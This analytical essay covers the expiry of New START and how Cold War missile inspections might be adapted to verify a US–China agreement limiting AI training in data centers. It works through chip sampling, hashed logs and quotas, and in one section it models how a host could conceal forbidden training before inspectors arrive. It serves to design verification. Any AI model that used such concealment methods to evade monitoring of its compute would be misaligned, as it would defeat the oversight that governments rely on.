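New START expired on February 5, 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than fifty years. Putin had offered to observe the treaty's numerical limits for another year if the United States did the same, but his offer would not have brought back inspectors. Trump called the idea good but never formally accepted it, according to Fakti.bg's Bulgarian summary of a Reuters report.

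Hours after New START ended, Trump described it as badly negotiated and called for a modernized replacement. When reporters asked whether the United States and Russia had agreed to keep to its terms in the meantime, his spokeswoman Karoline Leavitt replied, "Not to my knowledge," according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US urges three-way Russia, China nuclear deal, after treaty ends*. Axios had reported talks on an informal six-month extension, but the Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said he could hardly imagine an informal arrangement on such a subject.

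The two governments did agree that week to restore high-level contacts between their armed forces, which they had suspended in 2021. Their officials met in Geneva on February 23 to discuss a possible treaty with more parties, and the Americans planned a similar meeting with Chinese officials the next day. Little seems to have followed. RIA Novosti's *Песков* (2026) reports that on October 20 Peskov was still saying the two countries urgently needed to resume their dialogue on strategic stability.

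Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement included no steps to limit arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the statement also gave no timetable, and that Putin said it would not force any country to comply.

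Inspections came up only in an interview that Trump gave to Fox News before the meeting. According to Fakti.bg's *Trump Open to Nuclear Inspections in the US, Russia and China*, he said yes when the interviewer asked whether he would propose them in all three countries. Kommersant's *Трамп допустил проведение ядерных инспекций в России, Китае и США* (2026) calls the answer inexact. In the words it quotes, which fall far short of a proposal, Trump talked about his good relations with Russia and China and said he could not reveal exactly what they were doing. As of December 2026, the United States and Russia had no agreed right to inspect each other's nuclear forces and no date for talks on restoring one.

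## What a US–China agreement on AI could take from these inspections

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks of advanced AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. Neither government has publicly proposed inspecting AI sites, and the inspections Trump discussed in his November Fox News interview concerned nuclear forces. But several groups of researchers have used the INF Treaty and START to work out how the two countries might inspect each other's data centers, where companies train and run AI models on specialized chips.

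### The talks up to December 2026

The White House announced the dialogue on September 25, at the end of a summit in Washington. Its purpose was to "exchange views on risks and benefits," according to *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (Khaleej Times, 2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House called it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and said it would meet by November.

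On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before their release. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes him as wanting a relationship based on "balance and reciprocity." A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no one had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

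Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the meeting includes this agreement (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

Inspectors would struggle to check such a promise, because it concerns what officers and software do in a command post. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, judges that governments could verify rules on AI in data centers within a few years with serious effort. It is much less hopeful about verifying detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons.

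The incident channel resembles the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which carried the notices of missile inspections. It could also carry notices of AI inspections, but the two governments haven't yet agreed on rules for its first task, sharing reports of incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

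China's published position on arms control leaves little room for compulsory inspections. In its 2025 white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, China's State Council Information Office says each state should carry out nuclear transparency voluntarily and according to its own conditions. It gives most weight to openness about intentions and policies, whereas INF inspectors counted missiles. The office wants the United Nations to play the pivotal role on AI and other new technologies.

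Toda Peace Institute's *China's expanding arms control agenda* finds that China's white papers are consistently skeptical of exclusive arrangements and contain no commitments on verification. But China agreed to a two-country dialogue in September, so its preference for the United Nations is not absolute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, collects more encouraging statements in its memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), including Xi's 2026 call for "technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems." Xi did not say that foreigners should do the monitoring. Soviet statements before 1986 would also have been a poor guide to what Gorbachev accepted in 1987, but Soviet policy changed before the inspections began.

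### What researchers have taken from the two treaties

Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) examines whether the methods used in nuclear treaties could verify rules on training AI models with large numbers of specialized chips. It concludes that the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those that nuclear negotiators managed, provided that governments prepared for them. They would need affordable ways to check chips without exposing the data and software on them, and a small initial inspection system with the legal authority to expand it quickly.

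INF and START are among his examples of starting small, since the two sides inspected intermediate-range missiles before the more important long-range ones. He also used the treaties to answer the worry that data center locations are too sensitive to disclose, since the United States and the Soviet Union had told each other where their nuclear bases were.

Mauricio Baker found no known major failure in the INF, START and New START verification systems, and wrote that the systems had detected the few known attempts at serious violations. Inspectors contributed less to this record than it suggests. The United States accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty with the 9M729 missile thirteen years after inspections under the treaty had ended, so it must have learned about the missile in other ways. Neither inspectors nor satellites found the SS-23s in Eastern Europe, though Moscow may not have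 violated the treaty by transferring them.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025), contains a draft agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop AI development from advancing towards superintelligence. The agreement would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs. Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring.

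Under this draft, challenge inspections would be one of several ways to find hidden chips, along with supply-chain records, electricity monitoring and whistleblowers. Once the coalition found the chips, inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to them. This is closer to the permanent monitoring at Votkinsk than to the short-notice visits, and would require far more people.

Researchers generally agree that inspectors could physically get into data centers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates periodic or surprise inspections of data centers, chip factories and chip stores as "currently deployable," but labor-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. It also cites work on AI audits by Brundage and colleagues, whose highest level of assurance combines short-notice visits with destructive tests of sample chips and continuous monitoring for active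 deception. They did not consider that level feasible yet. An inspector could therefore enter the building today but might not be able to tell if the host was lying about what the chips had been doing.

There is less agreement about who should inspect. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* found that in 58 of 61 verification mechanisms in two-party agreements, the parties inspected each other, as they did under INF and START. It recommends starting with two-country arrangements in which governments oversee laboratories, while preparing an international inspectorate for later. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) uses the same database but argues that exchanges between two countries will not be enough, and proposes a new international organization. The database figures show how often negotiators chose mutual inspection, but not whether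 it worked better than the alternatives. Mutual inspection has far more precedent for an agreement between only the United States and China, but China's stated preference for the United Nations favors an international body.

### From missile bases to data centers

The table gives a possible AI counterpart for each main element of the missile inspections.

| Missile treaties | AI agreement | Main difficulty |
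|---|---|---|
| Declared site, with coordinates and numbers of missiles | Data center above an agreed size, with coordinates, numbers of chips and a floor plan | Choosing the size |
| Item of inspection: a missile, stage or launcher | AI chip with a serial number | A chip looks the same whatever it is computing |
| Quota of 10 to 20 visits a year | A similar number, perhaps adjusted to each side's number of sites | The two sides may have very different numbers of sites |
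| Point of entry | Two or three airports in each country | An airport near only one data center gives away the destination |
| Designation 4 to 24 hours after the planned landing | The same | The host can change software within minutes |
| Movement restrictions | No removal of chips or storage drives, and no deletion of records | Satellites cannot see a deletion |
| Suspect-site list of three plants a side | Large undeclared users of electricity, chip plants and chip warehouses | A cheater can avoid the listed places |
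| In-country escort | Government officers and the company's engineers | Neither government has an organization for this work |

The INF lists had 161 sites. Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, an advanced Nvidia chip, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A list of every place with that many chips could have thousands of entries, and 20 visits a year would cover very few of them. A quota makes more sense for a list of the largest data centers. If each side declared 100 centers, 20 visits a year would give each center a one-in-five chance of a visit.

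The size of an inspection quota is a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and no calculation can settle it. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* makes this point about the number of inspections each side proposed in the 1963 test-ban talks.

At an SS-20 base, inspectors could count all nine missiles. They could not check 40,000 chips in 24 hours, but they could compare a random sample of serial numbers with the declared list. If 1 percent of the chips, or 400, were missing or had been replaced by dummies, the chance that a sample of 300 would include at least one of these would be about:

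1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 95 percent

Ten inspectors working in pairs would have to check 60 chips a pair, or two and a half an hour.

An agreement would also have to cover data centers in third countries. The Straits Times reported that in the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the U.S. Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centers where Chinese customers can rent computing power. If each side declared only the data centers on its own territory, inspectors would miss the ones abroad, as INF inspectors missed the SS-23s in the depots of Soviet allies. The December 1987 agreement between the United States and five allied governments is a model for including sites abroad, but each host country would have to consent.

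An AI agreement could adapt START's short list of plants by listing the places where a hidden data center would be easiest to run or supply. Large AI data centers need a lot of electricity, so a big power user that had declared no chips would be an obvious candidate. The owner of an aluminum smelter could end an inspection by showing where the electricity went, much as START escorts could by measuring a door to show that it was too small for the items inspectors were looking for. A chip plant would be better suited to permanent monitors at the gate, because the other side would want a running count of the chips that left.

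The list would have the same weakness as START's, since a government could build a secret data center at an unlisted site. A right to request visits to such sites, like the one in START, would help little because the host could refuse. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states have historically not used formal challenge inspections when the violator had a powerful protector. They would let unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so that no state had to make an accusation. An automatic trigger could also help between the United States and China, where the difficulty would be the accusation itself. But the two governments would have to agree in advance on whose measurements to accept, and neither is likely to trust the other's satellites.

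An inspection system also needs people on both sides who know the rules. The On-Site Inspection Agency had less than six months between Reagan's order and its first inspection, but it could draw on officers who already knew missiles and Russian. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says that Beijing has many agencies with an interest in AI but none with clear authority to evaluate the risks of advanced models. The American evaluation process is voluntary, incomplete and contested. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* says that the United States sent technical experts to the two countries' May 2024 meeting on AI in Geneva, while China sent political and foreign policy officials.

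Recruiting inspectors would also be a problem. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An agreement could require fewer such engineers if its inspectors did simple tasks, such as reading serial numbers and comparing files, much as INF inspectors used tape measures.

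### Twenty-nine hours at a data center

On the fastest INF timetable, the host country had 29 hours' warning before the inspectors reached the gate, and the site had at most nine hours. Suppose the operator of a declared data center is using its 40,000 AI chips, in 5,000 eight-chip servers, to train a model that the agreement forbids. The operator could try to hide the chips or the training.

To hide the chips, workers would have to disconnect the servers and load them onto trucks. If 40 two-person crews could each remove two servers an hour, emptying the building would take:

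5,000 ÷ (40 × 2) = 62.5 hours

In 29 hours the crews would remove 2,320 servers, fewer than half of the total. In nine hours they would remove 720. Eighty-seven crews working without a break could just finish in 29 hours, but the host would not know the inspectors' destination for the first 20. To use all 29 hours, it would need that many crews at every data center where it had something to hide. It would also need somewhere to put the chips, and it could not use them until it found a building with enough power and cooling.

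Hiding the training would be much easier. The operator could begin as soon as the first message arrived, without waiting to learn which site the team had chosen. An engineer could stop the training with one command, delete the logs and the saved copies of the model, and load a permitted model instead. INF-style movement restrictions would start 21 hours after the first message and would stop only trucks, so the inspectors would arrive to find 40,000 declared chips doing legal work.

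The operator might not even have to stop. Suppose that each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the peak speed of an H100, and achieves 40 percent of that in practice. The center would then reach the 10²⁴ FLOP at which Scher and colleagues would ban training in:

10²⁴ ÷ (40,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 62,500 seconds, or about 17 hours

If the inspecting party gave notice when the training began, its team would reach the gate almost 12 hours after the training had passed the limit. Shorter notice would not solve this, because an inspector would still have to be in the right building on the right day.

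The inspectors would therefore need records made before anyone knew they were coming. A cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file, can help protect such records. Changing the file even slightly produces a different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file. An AI company could send the other government a hash of its activity logs every hour without revealing their contents.

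*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes this kind of commitment for every checkpoint (a copy of the model that the developer saves during training). At least one independent body would hold the hashes. *If you can't trust, then verify* describes a device that hashes every question users ask a model and every answer it gives. The operator checks that each hash contains no secrets before it leaves the building, and keeps the original data on site for an agreed period.

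An inspection might then run as follows. The team chooses 60 hours at random from the past six months and asks for the logs. The operator produces them, and the inspectors calculate the hashes and compare them with the ones their government received at the time. A different hash shows that someone has altered the log, and a missing log would itself be a violation. If the operator had altered the logs for 5 percent of the hours, the chance that the sample would include at least one of them would be:

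1 − 0.95⁶⁰ = 95 percent

The inspectors would also need to know that the logs were complete. A center with 40,000 chips has 960,000 chip-hours available each day. If the logs accounted for only 900,000, and electricity meters showed that all the chips had been working, the operator would have to explain the other 60,000. At the speed assumed above, 60,000 chip-hours would be enough for 8.6 × 10²² FLOP, which is above the level at which Scher and colleagues would require monitoring.

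None of this would expose an operator who wrote a false log in the first place. To catch that, inspectors would have to rerun a small part of the recorded work and see whether the results match. For this, *Verification for International AI Governance* suggests verification hardware in ordinary data centers and a separate data center that both sides have verified. That center would run computations that protect private data, so neither side would have to hand over its models. Both countries would have to build this equipment and trust it before the first inspection.

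The host could order every declared data center to keep all its logs, checkpoints and storage drives as soon as the first notice of an inspection arrived, and could stop chips from leaving the inspected site once the team named it. Telling 100 data centers not to delete files for two or three days would require little more than extra storage space, whereas stopping traffic at 72 missile bases for every inspection would have been very disruptive.

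Unlike a missile inspector, an AI inspector with six months of reliable logs could check what a data center had been doing long before the inspection team arrived. A violator would therefore gain less by stopping when the notice came.

### Measuring software

Software has no length or weight to measure, which is the most basic objection to using the missile treaties as a model. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that treaties like INF relied on physical measurements that trained experts could check against objective standards. AI has no comparable method of detecting harmful results before they happen. Researchers who study the inner workings of models cannot yet produce evidence that experts on all sides would accept.

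Scher and colleagues reply that the chips can serve as the physical object, because they are expensive and specialized and an advanced model needs thousands of them. This works for a limit on the amount of training but not for a rule against dangerous abilities because, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out, the same chips can train a medical model or one that writes cyberweapons. A limit on training would also weaken over time, since better methods let developers build a more capable model with the same number of operations.

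INF inspectors faced a smaller version of this problem when they had to tell SS-25 missiles from SS-20s, which they did by measuring neutrons and opening a canister at random. AI inspectors might use electricity consumption or traffic between chips to tell training from ordinary use, and then examine a few jobs closely. But the United States and the Soviet Union needed more than 18 months to agree on the neutron detector. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say AI capabilities change on a cycle of six to 24 months, so a similar delay could leave inspectors with a test for systems that developers had already replaced.

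They conclude more broadly that inspection rules for AI would need continuous revision. The missile treaties are somewhat encouraging here, since the parties kept amending their working rules, about once every ten months under the INF Treaty. But those changes adjusted a method that both sides already accepted, and an unexpected advance in AI might require a different method.

### Private companies and their secrets

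Private companies own most of the American sites that inspectors would want to see. Soviet inspectors also visited the plants of private companies, Hercules and General Dynamics, but those companies sold missiles to the government, which gave it strong leverage over them. A cloud company has thousands of other customers, whose data might be on the servers being inspected. The United States would probably need a law that obliges owners to admit inspectors and protects those customers.

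Companies might find the record-keeping easier than the visits. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, which proposes sending human auditors into American and Chinese laboratories, says AI companies already save logs of their experiments and computing jobs. Most also record their employees' screens and keystrokes. But a company can edit its own logs, so they would be much more useful to a foreign inspector if the company had sent out a hash of each log when it recorded the log.

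Theft is a more serious worry for AI than it was for missiles. American officials gave up "anytime, anywhere" inspections in 1987 to protect secrets that were harder to steal than an AI model is. A Soviet inspector could see a Pershing II but could not take it away, whereas someone who copied a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, would have the model itself. An inspector's device could also carry software that damaged the host's systems.

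Precautions like those in the missile treaties, where escorts operated the cameras and covered the warheads, could reduce this risk. In a data center, the company's engineers could operate every keyboard while the inspectors watched, and only hashes and signed reports would leave the building. Mauricio Baker acknowledges that some people would still worry about having inspectors near sensitive information, but notes that states put up with this in the nuclear case.

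His comparison is persuasive for counting chips, which an inspector could do without accessing a network. It is weaker for checking logs and repeating parts of a training job, which require access to the information the company most wants to protect. The method would have to be secure against a well-funded intelligence service, and a host could reasonably refuse entry until its own experts had tested the equipment. Soviet officials took a similar position on the X-ray scanner at Votkinsk.

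### Two unequal countries

The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026) argues against any AI treaty with China. It says Beijing wants AI arms control because China is behind in several critical areas and intends to cheat. In its view, American companies would obey a treaty because American law would enforce it, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese organizations did not. It compares this with Soviet behavior during the Cold War.

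NIPP's objection is a good argument against relying on promises, but also a reason to want inspections. The United States negotiated inspections with the Soviet Union because it expected Soviet officials to cheat if they could. American journalists, courts and company employees would probably expose an American violation sooner than anyone in China could expose a Chinese one, so American inspectors would have more to learn from their visits than Chinese inspectors would. The objection is strongest for secret sites, since a government willing to cheat would keep its illegal work out of the data centers on the list.

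The difference in openness would also affect how willing each side was to host inspectors. The Soviet Union had more to hide than the United States, so under the reciprocity model in the previous section it had a weaker reason to keep admitting them. With AI, both the United States and China might be in that position. China is secretive about its government and armed forces, while the United States has a technological lead to protect. VOA reported that McGuire, speaking at the Council on Foreign Relations, said China was still close enough to believe it could catch up. American officials were restricting China's remote access to chips in November, so they would be reluctant to let Chinese engineers into the buildings that housed the best ones.

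Equal inspection quotas would give unequal coverage if one country had many more data centers. With 20 visits a year, a country could inspect 40 percent of 50 sites but only 10 percent of 200. The INF parties accepted a similar imbalance. An AI agreement could instead let each side inspect the same share of the other's sites each year. For 20 percent coverage, the country with 50 sites would host 10 visits a year and the country with 200 would host 40. The government hosting 40 might find that hard to defend at home, but it could reduce the number by moving its chips into fewer sites.

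### Limits on machines that stay in use

INF inspections became easier as the two countries destroyed their missiles, but an AI agreement would probably leave nearly all the chips running. Even the strict draft by Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing AI models. Data centers would remain valuable and full of secrets, and finding a chip in one would not by itself prove a violation.

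START and New START are better precedents in this respect because their inspectors visited bases in daily use. A data center could likewise keep serving customers while inspectors checked serial numbers and old logs, and pause only the few servers they wanted to examine.

But legal activity also makes illegal activity easier to hide. American officials made this argument in early 1987, when both sides still planned to keep some missiles. A secret AI project could get engineers, software and replacement chips from the legal industry. An agreement that left the industry running would therefore need inspections at undeclared sites more than the INF Treaty did. The United States decided in 1987 that it could not accept such inspections on its own territory.
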